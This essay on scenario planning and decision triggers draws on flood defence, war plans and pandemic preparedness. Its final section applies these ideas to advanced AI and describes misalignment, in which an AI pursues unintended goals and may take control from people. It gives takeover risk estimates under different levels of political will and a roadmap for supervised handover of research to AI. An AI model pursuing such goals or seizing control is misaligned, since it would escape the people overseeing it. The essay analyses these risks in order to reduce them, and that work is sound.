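The hardest number to estimate is the chance that the signpost would appear in the residual, because nobody has described those futures. If that chance were 30 percent instead of 20, the probability of A would rise only to about 38 percent. People who cannot think of another explanation for an event will probably set this number too low and become too confident in the scenario they have described.

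Planners can also count the same evidence twice. A second, independent signpost as strong as the first would raise the probability of future A from 46 to 73 percent. But if the second report came from the same farms as the first, the probability should stay at 46 percent.

### Deciding what to drop

After the signpost, B has a probability of 7.7 percent, just below the 8 percent threshold for starting a coronavirus plan that costs 4 units and prevents a loss of 50. If the ministry has not started the plan, it should not start now. If it has already spent 3 of the 4 units, spending the last one still prevents the whole loss, so finishing is worthwhile at any probability above 2 percent. The probability at which a ministry stops a plan should therefore usually be lower than the one at which it would start.

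Restarting also takes time, because a research team that has broken up is slow to replace. So the official might decide to stop new coronavirus research if the probability of B falls below 4 percent, but keep the virus samples and a list of trained staff. It helps to write this decision down at the beginning, because once B looks unlikely, the people who know most about the coronavirus plan will be those whose jobs depend on it.

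### Setting a trigger

An earlier trigger leaves more time to act but causes more false alarms. Suppose the ministry cannot make a vaccine until it knows the influenza strain. Ordering the vaccine costs 4. If A is coming and the order is early enough, it prevents a loss of 50. The official considers three triggers based on the number of infected farm workers. For simplicity, a late order counts as no order in the table.

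| Order after | Chance of ordering in time in A | Chance of a false alarm otherwise | Average value if a false alarm costs 4 | Average value if it costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 90% | 50% | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 30 cases | 75% | 15% | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 100 cases | 40% | 3% | 3.6 | 3.4 |

For example, the first row gives 0.2 × 0.9 × 46 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 = 6.7. If a false alarm wastes only the order, the ministry should act after 10 cases, although it would then order a useless vaccine in half the futures without an influenza pandemic. If a false alarm also leads people to ignore the next warning, which adds a loss of 8, the ministry should wait for 30 cases.

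The best trigger also depends on how likely A was before the cases began. If that probability was 46 percent, the ministry should act after 10 cases even at the higher cost. It could also use two triggers, reserving factory space cheaply at 10 cases and placing the full order at 30.

### Military warning lists

Armies have long used signposts. After North Korea's invasion of the South surprised Washington in June 1950, American intelligence agencies set up a joint Watch Committee to look for signs of a Soviet attack. Its analysts worked from *indicator lists* of steps an enemy would probably take before a war, such as recalling reservists, taking trucks from farms, and moving ammunition and field hospitals forward. The best indicators are steps that an attacker can hardly avoid and that would be expensive to take as a bluff.

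In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union took many of these steps near Czechoslovakia, whose government had begun political reforms. American analysts saw the build-up but disagreed about whether its purpose was to invade or to frighten the Czechoslovak leaders. President Johnson learned of the invasion from the Soviet ambassador on the evening it began. A reconnaissance satellite had photographed some of the final preparations, but it returned its film to Earth in a capsule, and analysts saw the pictures only after the invasion had begun.

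The indicators were accurate but fitted both explanations. If reservists are called up before 90 percent of invasions and 60 percent of bluffs, seeing a call-up multiplies the odds of an invasion rather than a bluff by only 1.5.

Israel's failure in 1973 had more to do with interpretation. Its defence depended on reservists, and its military intelligence had promised at least 48 hours' warning to mobilise them. That spring, Israel raised its readiness at considerable expense after signs that Egypt might attack. No attack came, which seemed to vindicate the intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, who had thought war unlikely.

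In the autumn, Egypt massed troops again under cover of an exercise. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could reach Israeli airfields, so it accepted the exercise as the explanation. It still rated war as unlikely after the families of Soviet advisers began to leave Egypt and Syria. A trusted source gave a definite warning in the early hours of 6 October, and the attack began at about two that afternoon. Analysts could have tested their theory earlier by listing things that an exercise would not involve, especially the evacuation of advisers' families.

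The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, made the opposite mistake. In 1981 it began RYAN, a programme to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. Its officers in London had to count lit windows in government buildings at night and report changes in the price paid to blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for Britain, said headquarters did not know that British donors are unpaid. He also said officers sent in alarming reports they did not believe because headquarters had asked for them.

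Analysts who track a long list of warning signs will nearly always see some of them. If the list has 300 signs and each appears by chance in 2 percent of weeks, about six will appear in an ordinary week. Analysts therefore need a record of ordinary weeks to compare with the current one.

Nobody can calculate a reliable error rate from these cases, because historians study surprise attacks much more than weeks when nothing happened, and a correct warning that helps deter an attack looks like a false alarm.

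### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Flood planners usually have more time than soldiers. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates in east London, keeps North Sea storm tides from flooding the city. Its designers expected it to last until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, began studying what should follow, and in 2012 it published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan.

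The planners could not say how far extreme water levels would rise. Their central scenario was 90 cm by 2100, and their worst case was first 4.2 metres and later 2.7. They drew up *adaptive pathways*, which are sequences of measures that start when the water reaches certain levels and that planners can change along the way. One pathway had these steps:

| Rise in water level | Measure |
|---|---|
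| 20–30 cm | Raise smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Rotate the Barrier's gates beyond their normal closed position and restore high walls upstream |
| 80–90 cm | Improve the Barrier and raise the defences downstream |

This pathway would cope with a rise of up to about 2.3 metres. A rise of 4.2 metres would require a new barrage across the estuary. The pathways are the same until the rise passes 50 cm, and even then switching between them is cheap. So the planners could agree on the first steps without agreeing on the worst case, and lowering the worst-case estimate from 4.2 to 2.7 metres did not affect near-term spending.

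They worked out when to decide on each measure by subtracting its lead time from the date it would be needed. Suppose a wall must be raised before the water has risen 30 cm, and the work takes ten years. Work must start when the rise reaches 26 cm if the water is rising 4 mm a year, but at 20 cm if it is rising 10 mm a year. A trigger set at a fixed water level would come too late if the rise sped up.

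The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the walls and the number of people on the flood plain. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. One of the most important limits is an average of 50 Barrier closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and shipping. Higher walls upstream would let the gates stay open on more high tides.

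The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14, more than twice the previous record of 24. Carbon Brief reported that of the 43 closures by 18 February, 38 were for flooding from the rain-swollen river and five were for high tides. Someone who looked only at the total could have concluded that the sea was rising much faster than expected.

The limit is an average, so one extreme year did not reach it. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring review, found no statistically significant increase in annual closures. This is weak reassurance, because only three years had more than ten closures and a real trend would be hard to detect in such uneven data. In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke calls 2013–14 a wake-up call, because nobody had planned for 50 closures and the same combination of storms could return. An average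 measures long-term wear well, but it does not show whether the Barrier could get through another winter like 2013–14.

Sea level is a clearer signpost but a slow one. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, it rose about 1.4 mm a year from 1911 to 2018, and 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018. At the faster rate, the total rise from 1990 to 2100 would be about 40 cm. The Environment Agency plans for 1.15 metres, the highest of the main official projections. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) describes a newer study projecting 40 to 60 cm around Britain by 2100. The agency considers the recent rate comparable to its high projection, in which the rise accelerates later, but warns that the match may not last. Planners therefore cannot tell from today's readings which future is coming, and by the time they can, it may be too late to start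 a new barrier.

The agency partly solved this by forecasting when it would reach the limit on closures. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes a simulation that combines sea-level rise with tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and errors in tide forecasts. Because of the results, the agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050.

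The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists other changes. The agency must now choose the Barrier's successor by 2040 instead of 2050, and will keep every option open until then because the options now differ less in their costs and benefits. It also now expects planning for the downstream defences to take 10 to 15 years instead of five. The deadline for those defences is still 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of 2035.

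These dates may already be too late. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that agency officials think the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, and that a new one could take 30 years to build. If so, a decision in 2040 would deliver a barrier in 2070, which meets the old deadline but misses the new one by 10 to 20 years. To finish by 2060, work would have to begin by 2030. According to the same report, closures are expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the upstream defences that should help limit them.

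The lead time was one of the numbers the planners misjudged. The original Barrier opened 31 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. Officials spent most of that time choosing a design and a site, and construction took only the last ten years.

The reviews identified the problem decades before the Barrier is due to fail, and London has not paid for the wrong replacement. But the planners had advantages that others may lack. The danger has one main cause, rising water, and the existing Barrier gives a high standard of protection, so waiting carried little risk at first. There is also little evidence from elsewhere. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018), who work on such plans themselves, cite research that found very little evaluation of how useful adaptive pathways are to decision-makers.

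### Making sure that somebody acts

A signpost can give a correct warning without leading anyone to change the plan. On 25 July 1990 Charles Allen, the American intelligence officer responsible for warning, put the chance of Iraqi military action against Kuwait above 60 percent. Arab leaders told Washington that Saddam Hussein was bluffing, and many American officials agreed. Nobody had agreed in advance what the government would do at that probability, and the United States took only small steps to deter him. Iraq invaded eight days after Allen's warning.

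Planners may also lack money and legal powers. On the Thames, the agency maintains only 12 percent of the fixed defences, or 39 percent by length, and landowners and other organisations maintain the rest. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some people at the agency doubt it can get enough landowners to cooperate on the upstream defences. The new barrier would cost at least £20 billion, and nobody has settled how to pay for it. The plan's advisory group has asked the government to provide long-term funding and give the plan legal force in local planning, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*.

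In the ministry's example, if there is only a 50 percent chance that officials will order the vaccine when cases reach 30, the trigger's value falls from 6.4 to 3.2. When a false alarm costs 4, that loss is more than ten times the difference between setting the trigger at 10 cases and at 30. The official should therefore spend less time on the exact case threshold and more on who will place the order and how it will be funded.

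One solution is to make action the default. The ministry could sign a contract under which the order goes out at 30 cases unless the minister cancels it in writing within two days, giving a reason. The minister could still stop the order if the strain turned out to be mild, but could not miss the deadline through inaction.

Fixed triggers are riskier against an opponent who knows them. An army can stay just below the level that would make its neighbour mobilise, or cross it repeatedly until the neighbour stops responding. Egypt's repeated exercises before October 1973 helped make the last one look routine. A government facing such an opponent should keep its triggers secret and change them from time to time. A health ministry, however, can publish its triggers so that hospitals and drug companies know when to expect an order.

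## What happened to planners with one plan and with several

The official in the invented ministry can calculate what each plan is worth, but real planners see only one future and rarely learn how another plan would have done in it. Their records do show what they believed, what they prepared and what actually happened.

### Germany in 1914

Before the First World War, the German General Staff expected to fight France and Russia together and thought the army too weak to attack both at once. It planned to defeat France quickly by marching through Belgium, then turn east. For some years it also kept a second plan, the great eastern deployment, which would send most of the army against Russia while France stayed passive, at least at first.

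Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, dropped the eastern plan in April 1913. Mombauer writes in *The Moltke Plan* that Moltke had concluded that France and Russia would mobilise at the same time, so there was little point in preparing for a passive France. One of his senior officers, Georg von Waldersee, also wanted to avoid "half measures", because Germany could be stronger than its enemies in only one place. Stein points out in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) that dropping the plan left Germany unable to fight Russia without fighting France first.

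On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser ordered mobilisation at five in the afternoon. Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London, reporting that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser told Moltke that the whole army would simply deploy in the east. Moltke (1922), in *Erinnerungen*, recalled answering that this was impossible. Planning the deployment of a million men took a year, he said, and an army sent east without such a plan would be a disorderly armed crowd with no food. He offered to move as many troops as the Kaiser liked once the planned deployment was complete. At about eleven that night the Kaiser showed him a telegram from the British king, who knew of no such guarantee. The ambassador had misunderstood, and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he wanted.

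The eastern plan would therefore have seemed useful for about six hours, because of a mistake. A spare plan can do harm if someone acts on a false report. If the staff had kept this one up to date, the Kaiser might have started sending the army east that evening, with France already mobilising behind it.

However, the plan could also have been valuable earlier in the crisis, because it would have let Germany support Austria against Russia without invading Belgium. Mombauer writes that Germany's actions united a divided British cabinet and gave Britain a perfect pretext for entering the war. Keeping the plan up to date would mainly have taken staff time. With stakes this high, even a small chance that France would stay out could have justified the work. The plan Germany used failed within six weeks, when the Battle of the Marne ended Germany's hope of a quick victory.

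Historians disagree about much of this:

- **Whether the army could have turned east.** General von Staab, who had run the army's railway section, claimed in 1925 that he could have moved four armies there, as HistoryNet recounts. He was defending his section's reputation, and nobody ever tested the claim. Moltke's account is not neutral either, since his widow published it to clear his name.
- **What the German plan was.** Terence Zuber argues that the famous "Schlieffen Plan", named after Moltke's predecessor, was a post-war invention and that German planning was basically defensive. Mombauer rejects this, citing pre-war documents in which Moltke says that he intends to attack France through Belgium. Stein reports that much of the profession also opposed Zuber, although the debate brought new sources to light.
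- **Whether the plan caused the war.** *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), a blog that reproduces work by the historian Holger Herwig, carries his argument that no war plan did. Mombauer believes that Germany's military leaders wanted a war, the sooner the better.

If Mombauer is right, Germany had a single plan partly because its generals preferred the war that plan described, and considering more scenarios might not have changed their minds.

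### The Rainbow plans

American planners also thought one enemy, Japan, the most likely, and between 1919 and 1938 they worked mainly on a plan for fighting it, called ORANGE. The US Army historian Morton writes in his essay *Germany First* that few war plans have ever been so detailed or taken so long to prepare. The planners revised ORANGE at least half a dozen times between 1924 and 1938. The plan assumed a war between the United States and Japan alone, which never happened.

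The same planners also studied a war against Britain (RED) and one against Britain and Japan together (RED-ORANGE), though they considered both very unlikely. Planning for RED-ORANGE required them to work out how to fight in two oceans at once. Their answer was to seek a decisive victory in the Atlantic, where the enemy was stronger, and stay on the defensive in the Pacific. They had almost stopped work on RED-ORANGE by 1935, and the two services never adopted a joint plan for it. In 1939 they reached much the same answer for a war against Germany, Italy and Japan.

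In June 1939 the Joint Board, which coordinated Army and Navy planning, ordered five plans. It called them RAINBOW because each dealt with a coalition, whereas most earlier "color" plans dealt with a single country.

| Plan | Major allies assumed | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| RAINBOW 1 | None | Defend North America and the northern part of South America |
| RAINBOW 2 | Britain and France | Attack Japan, with a limited role in Europe |
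| RAINBOW 3 | None | As in RAINBOW 1, with an early advance into the western Pacific |
| RAINBOW 4 | None | Defend the whole Western Hemisphere |
| RAINBOW 5 | Britain and France | Send forces to Europe or Africa to defeat Germany and Italy, and stay on the defensive against Japan |

After war broke out in Europe that September, RAINBOW 2 seemed to fit the situation best, according to *The War Plans*, a chapter by Maurice Matloff and Edwin Snell in the Army's official history. Britain and France controlled the Atlantic, so a Japanese attack looked like the only thing that would bring the United States into the war. The planners spent the winter on RAINBOW 2, and by April 1940 the Army had written four drafts.

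Germany then defeated France, and the drafts were of little use. The planners had been wrong about which future was most likely. They switched to RAINBOW 4, which had been their lowest priority a month earlier, and finished it by the end of May. When it became clear that Britain would survive, they returned to RAINBOW 5, which already described that situation, and completed it in April 1941 after talks with British officers.

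On 16 January 1941 President Roosevelt told his advisers that there was only "one chance in five" of Germany and Japan attacking the United States together. By 11 December the country was at war with both. This does not show that his estimate was too low, since events with a 20 percent chance sometimes happen. At that meeting he did not choose between the Atlantic and the Pacific. But ten days later he approved a statement for talks with the British that put the main effort against Germany, so preparations went ahead for war with both countries, the case he thought less likely.

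The United States kept to the central idea of RAINBOW 5, defeating Germany first, throughout the war, and Morton says that nobody ever successfully challenged that decision. The plan settled little else, and Morton calls it "neither a blueprint for victory nor a plan of operations" because it did not specify where or when American troops would land in Europe. The Pacific did not remain a minor theatre, and by the end of 1943 the United States had roughly as many servicemen deployed against Japan as against Germany.

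Some of ORANGE was useful too, even though its exact scenario never happened. By the mid-1930s planners expected to lose the Philippines early and then advance through the Marshall and Caroline Islands. Japan did take the Philippines in 1942, and the Navy's later advance across the central Pacific followed a similar route.

RAINBOW is better evidence for thinking through several futures on paper than for buying separate equipment for each. A committee of eight officers wrote the joint plans, so extra plans required few resources, although others prepared the detailed versions. The plans did not provide the ships and troops needed to hold the Philippines. The comparison with Germany is also uneven, because Moltke had one evening to revise his plan, while the Americans had more than two years and an ocean on each side.

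Abrahamson's *Rainbow* (2005) reviews Henry Gole's book about exercises at the Army War College between 1934 and 1940. The students' work influenced the RAINBOW plans and, according to a passage the review quotes, anticipated most of the war's major strategic questions. That may be true, but a reader who knows how the war went will notice the successful answers more easily than the exercises that led nowhere.

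### Britain's influenza plan

Britain's planning before COVID-19 resembled the health official's example. In July 2024 a public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, planning for influenza even though a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable" (The National, 2024). COVID-19 killed an estimated 230,000 people in Britain.

Officials had considered diseases other than influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* lists pandemic exercises going back to 2003, including Exercise Alice in 2016, which rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease. The government's 2017 National Risk Register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases, but it gave a possible death toll of up to 750,000 for influenza and up to 100 for an emerging disease.

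With those figures, the threshold rule would have favoured spending almost everything on influenza. A plan that halved deaths from an emerging disease would have saved 50 people by the register's estimate, but 115,000 by the actual death toll. The officials had probably assumed that any new disease would resemble SARS and MERS, which had caused limited outbreaks. Because they described the scenario too narrowly, a better estimate of its probability alone would not have corrected the plan.

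The inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on a single "reasonable worst case" for each risk and assess a wider range of scenarios. It also called for a new pandemic strategy, tested in a national exercise at least every three years.

Planning for the wrong pandemic is only part of the explanation. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, lists other flaws that the inquiry found, including that the number of institutions involved complicated planning. That would have caused trouble in an influenza pandemic too, and a coronavirus plan from the same system might also have been poor.

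The influenza preparations were of some use. Hospitals used masks and gloves from the pandemic stockpile in the first months of 2020, but it lacked the gowns they needed. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* says the inquiry thought better preparation might have reduced the deaths and the economic damage. The inquiry did not say that a separate coronavirus plan would have prevented most of the deaths.

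### Countries that had met SARS or MERS

A MERS outbreak in South Korea in 2015 infected 186 people and killed 38. Afterwards the country hired more disease investigators, built isolation rooms, gave officials legal powers to trace contacts through phone and card records, and created a fast way to approve tests in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known cases of COVID-19, officials asked companies to develop tests, and they approved the first one eight days later. In February a large outbreak began in Daegu, and South Korea controlled it without a national lockdown.

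The comparison with Britain suggests that this preparation saved many lives, but other countries complicate that explanation. The figures below are approximate official counts to the end of 2020, before vaccines could have had much effect.

| Country | Earlier outbreak | COVID-19 deaths | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 2003 | 7 | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | No large outbreak | 25 | 5 |
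| South Korea | MERS, 2015 | 900 | 17 |
| Japan | No large outbreak | 3,400 | 27 |
| Canada | SARS, 2003 | 15,700 | 410 |
| Britain | No large outbreak | 74,000 | 1,100 |

Experience of SARS or MERS does not explain most of the difference. Canada had more of it than Japan or New Zealand but did not do much better than either, and its death rate was about 15 times Japan's. New Zealand began with an influenza plan, then closed its borders and imposed a strict lockdown. Being an island helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain is also an island. The counts also depend on how much each country tested, but differences in testing could not account for gaps this large.

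Preparation is the most likely reason South Korea had tests so quickly. It explains less of the difference in deaths, which also reflects border controls, mask wearing, the timing of restrictions and luck. Much of what South Korea prepared would also have been useful against a virus unrelated to MERS. Emergency approval of tests, for example, is a general measure, even though MERS prompted it. So the case supports learning from a specific scenario, but it is weaker evidence for a plan that works only in that scenario.

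### Costly preparations for futures that did not come

Germany began a huge expansion of its navy in 1898. Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed it, expected the British to blockade the German coast at close range in a war, and he concentrated preparations on a decisive battle near the island of Heligoland. In 1912 the British started planning a distant blockade instead, across the English Channel and near Scotland. Stein describes a war game the following year in which the German fleet attacked the British in their own waters and was annihilated, but the German navy did not develop another plan.

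When war came, the battleships mostly stayed on the defensive while the blockade continued. They forced Britain to keep a larger fleet ready, but submarines and minelayers would have been more useful against a distant blockade, and Tirpitz had long kept their numbers down. The fleet also took money from the army, whose offensive in France failed partly because it had too few divisions. More money might not have fixed this, since the War Ministry had resisted enlarging the army.

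In 1976 the United States prepared for a pandemic that never came. In February a new strain of swine influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. More than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn. The virus did not spread, and officials stopped the programme in December after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

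Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the decision for the government in 1978 and reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at anywhere from about 2 to 20 percent. If mass vaccination would have saved 50,000 lives in a severe pandemic (an invented figure), then at a 2 percent chance it would have saved 1,000 lives on average, so having a vaccine ready was reasonable even for the sceptics.

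Vaccinating people before anyone saw the virus spread is harder to defend. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would justify stockpiling the vaccine instead. A stockpile would have cost nearly as much and left less time to vaccinate people if the virus had returned, but it would have avoided almost all the cases of paralysis. The government had prepared for a plausible future without deciding what evidence it would need before starting vaccinations, the most harmful step.

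Britain's stockpile of the influenza drug Tamiflu is a more ordinary example. The government had spent £424 million on it by 2013. Doctors used some of it in the mild pandemic of 2009, but the drug did not help against COVID-19. The stockpile was not necessarily a bad purchase, but an assessment of it should count the £424 million as well as whatever the drug would have saved in a severe influenza pandemic.

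### Experiments on scenario planning

Researchers cannot rerun history with a different plan, but they can give some people several scenarios and compare their judgements with other people's. In a study published in 1993, the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker asked business students for ranges they thought would contain uncertain quantities. Most people give ranges that are too narrow. Students who worked through scenarios generally widened theirs, but very extreme scenarios did not have the same effect, apparently because the students found them hard to believe. Wider ranges are an improvement only if they contain the true answer more often.

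Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied experts in freight transport instead of students. The experts judged proposed long-term investments before and after using scenarios. After working with a single scenario, they tended to favour investments that would do well in it. Using several scenarios did not, on average, change how confident they were, so the study did not support the claim that scenarios cure overconfidence. But the experts came to prefer more flexible investments. The study did not show whether these would turn out better.

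Studies that measured accuracy are less encouraging. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists considered detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. Their probabilities for incompatible outcomes then added up to well over 100 percent, another example of the unpacking effect, and their forecasts became less accurate. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were affected most because they found something plausible in every story.

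Mellers and colleagues (2014) ran a larger trial in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. They randomly assigned volunteers to probability training, scenario training, or no training, and scored their forecasts against real events. The scenario training taught people to consider more possible futures while keeping their probabilities consistent. It helped less than the probability training, which taught people to start from how often similar events had happened.

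Scenarios can also make decisions worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave some participants optimistic and pessimistic scenarios as well as past sales figures. The scenarios could harm their forecasts of demand and their decisions about how much to produce. A good summary of past sales was probably a better guide than a story, as it often is when a situation has many precedents.

These results are consistent with using scenarios to find options planners would otherwise overlook and to test whether a plan is flexible, while estimating probabilities separately. None of these experiments gave one group a single plan and another group several, then compared how well they coped with what happened. That would be the most direct test of the argument for separate plans.

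### What hindsight and missing cases hide

People who know what happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked students to read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending. Each of these groups rated its ending as more likely than students who were told no ending did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. A report that calls COVID-19 "foreseeable" has the same problem. A coronavirus pandemic was certainly possible, but calling it foreseeable does not show what probability a careful official should have given it in 2015.

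Outcomes also affect judgements of competence. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described medical decisions to students and varied only the result. The students rated the same decision as worse when the patient died. A planner with one plan will similarly look wise or foolish depending on whether the future the plan was made for arrives.

Studying only the cases where disaster struck causes a different error, because a historian can't tell from those cases alone whether a plan was worth its cost. Suppose 100 governments each face a 20 percent chance of a disaster and buy a plan that costs 15 and prevents a loss of 50. The disaster strikes 20 of them. A historian who studies those 20 will find that the plan saved each of them a net 35, and will recommend it to everyone. But the other 80 governments lost 15 each, so the 100 governments together lost 80 × 15 − 20 × 35 = 500. If the plan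 had cost 4, they would have gained 600 together, and the historian's advice would have been right.

The cases in this section share a weakness, because most come from wars and pandemics that happened. Nobody has compiled a comparable list of plans that governments made for likely dangers and then discarded, or of dangers they ignored without harm. A ministry could start its own. Before anyone knows the outcome, it would record each scenario's probability, the cost of the plan and the loss the plan should prevent. It would keep the entry whether or not the scenario happened. Of 50 scenarios given a 20 percent probability, about ten should happen. If only two did, the ministry would have good reason to think that it was overestimating the dangers and paying for too many plans.

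## Planning for advanced AI under several scenarios

People who plan for advanced AI have no earlier case to compare their estimates with, as a health ministry does when it plans for a pandemic. Informed people disagree about what kind of AI is coming, how hard companies and governments will try to make it safe, and how rival countries will behave. The scenarios below cover three kinds of technology, five levels of political will and four international situations. That makes 60 combinations, although some cannot occur, such as a worldwide halt that nobody in power wants.

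### Three kinds of AGI

Steven Byrnes sorts future AGI into three kinds. *Brain-like AGI* would run on the same sort of algorithms that make people intelligent, whether programmers copied them from the brain or reinvented them. *Prosaic AGI* would come from methods like today's. The third kind, "other", covers everything else. Byrnes considers all three likely enough to plan for. In the June 2026 revision of his argument, he puts the probability that AGI will be brain-like enough for his research to be very relevant at well over 50 percent.

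Different kinds of advanced AI call for different safety work. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to build its own model of the world, use it to make plans, and learn from rewards which plans to prefer. He thinks its motives could be unlike any human's, and that it would be far more ruthless than language models, which he finds mostly nice and sometimes weird. Making it safe would mean designing rewards that lead it to care about people, and nobody knows how to do that. Much of the safety work on language models, such as checking the reasoning they write out before they answer, would be of little use for a brain-like AGI.

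The kinds can also overlap. Byrnes compares his list with guesses someone in 1870 might have made about future aircraft. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds, used propellers like those on airships and added many ideas of their own, so several guesses would have been partly right. AGI could be a similar mixture, or language models could do the research that produces a brain-like successor. A planner who wants probabilities that add up to 100% should therefore ask which kind will reach AGI *first*.

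Recent evidence favours prosaic AGI. The evaluator METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. In November 2026 it reported that, on its largely software tasks, the length AI models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If the trend continued, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, or by autumn 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was similar, at the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his July 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast.

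Byrnes thinks language models are far from being able to found a company and build it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. METR's 27-hour figure comes from much shorter, less messy tasks with checkable answers, so it does not refute him. But such fast progress is more likely if today's methods lead to AGI than if they are about to stall, so it should raise the probability of prosaic AGI.

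### Whether the exact weights matter

Byrnes remarks that if people are going to do safety research on all three kinds anyway, the exact probabilities hardly affect the decision. This is true when deciding whether to work on each kind at all, because the stakes are so high that a scenario warrants a dedicated plan whether its chance is 10 percent or 60 percent.

Researchers' time is limited, however, so someone also has to decide how much of it to spend on each kind of AGI. Suppose there are 100 safety researchers and returns to their work are logarithmic, so the best share of researchers for each kind equals its probability. Suppose also that the true probabilities are 60 percent for prosaic AGI, 30 percent for brain-like AGI and 10 percent for other kinds. Dividing the researchers 50, 40 and 10 does as much harm as losing about two of them, while dividing them 30, 60 and 10 does as much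 harm as losing 19. Byrnes is right that small errors in the weights do little harm, but he and the forecasters who expect prosaic AGI within a few years disagree by much more than that.

An individual choosing a topic may still be able to ignore the dispute, because existing effort is uneven. If 90 researchers already work on prosaic AGI and five on brain-like AGI (invented figures), the next one should join the five unless prosaic AGI is more than 18 times as likely. With square-root returns, the threshold falls to about four times, and the probabilities matter again. Byrnes specialises in brain-like AGI and is glad that others work on the rest.

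### How hard the world tries

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts futures into five levels of political will and describes a plan for each. The plans address the risk of *misalignment*, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and may eventually take control from people.

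| Plan | Who is trying | Time for safety work | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, under a strong agreement | About 10 years | Large investment in safety while AI improves slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months, using up its lead | Quick alignment work, then handing research over to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | No lead to spend, and little computing power | Getting safety research out of AI models and preparing a plausibly safe handover |
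| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Building political will |

In October 2025, Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, 75 percent under Plan E, and about 45 percent under Plan D, which resembles today's world. According to *the current bottleneck is political will* (2026), he had raised his Plan A estimate to about 19 percent by July 2026.

Plan A is by far the safest of the five, but Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go to Plans C and D because they are more likely. *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent in July 2026. Suppose the true figures are 10 percent for Plan A and 40 percent for Plan D, and that a technical advance would cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points under either plan. Producing that advance for Plan A would reduce the risk by 0.2 points on average, compared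 with 0.8 points for Plan D.

This calculation treats political will as something planners must prepare for but cannot change. The head of the French think tank CeSIA objects to that assumption in *the current bottleneck is political will*. On Greenblatt's newer figures, each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A cuts the risk by 0.26 points, so a campaign that moved three points would reduce risk about as much as the technical advance for Plan D. The essay estimates that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate and proposes a ratio nearer one to one.

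The essay's author acknowledges a conflict of interest, since the think tank does this kind of advocacy. The essay also cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best methods of persuasion, changed attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. Nobody knows how much advocacy it would take to shift three points of probability, so the case for moving people into advocacy depends mainly on how few are doing it now.

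### Why a few months call for different work

With ten years available, developers can stop whenever a model looks dangerous and start again with a different design. A company with a lead of a few months has to choose when to spend it. A draft by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, recommends these steps to a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead:

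1. Prepare while AI models are still too weak to be a major danger or to speed up safety research much.
2. Keep improving the models, and use them for safety research under close supervision.
3. Pause when they are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, and spend most of the lead on making them trustworthy.
4. Hand over the management of further AI development deliberately, with some of the lead left so that the AI systems don't have to rush.

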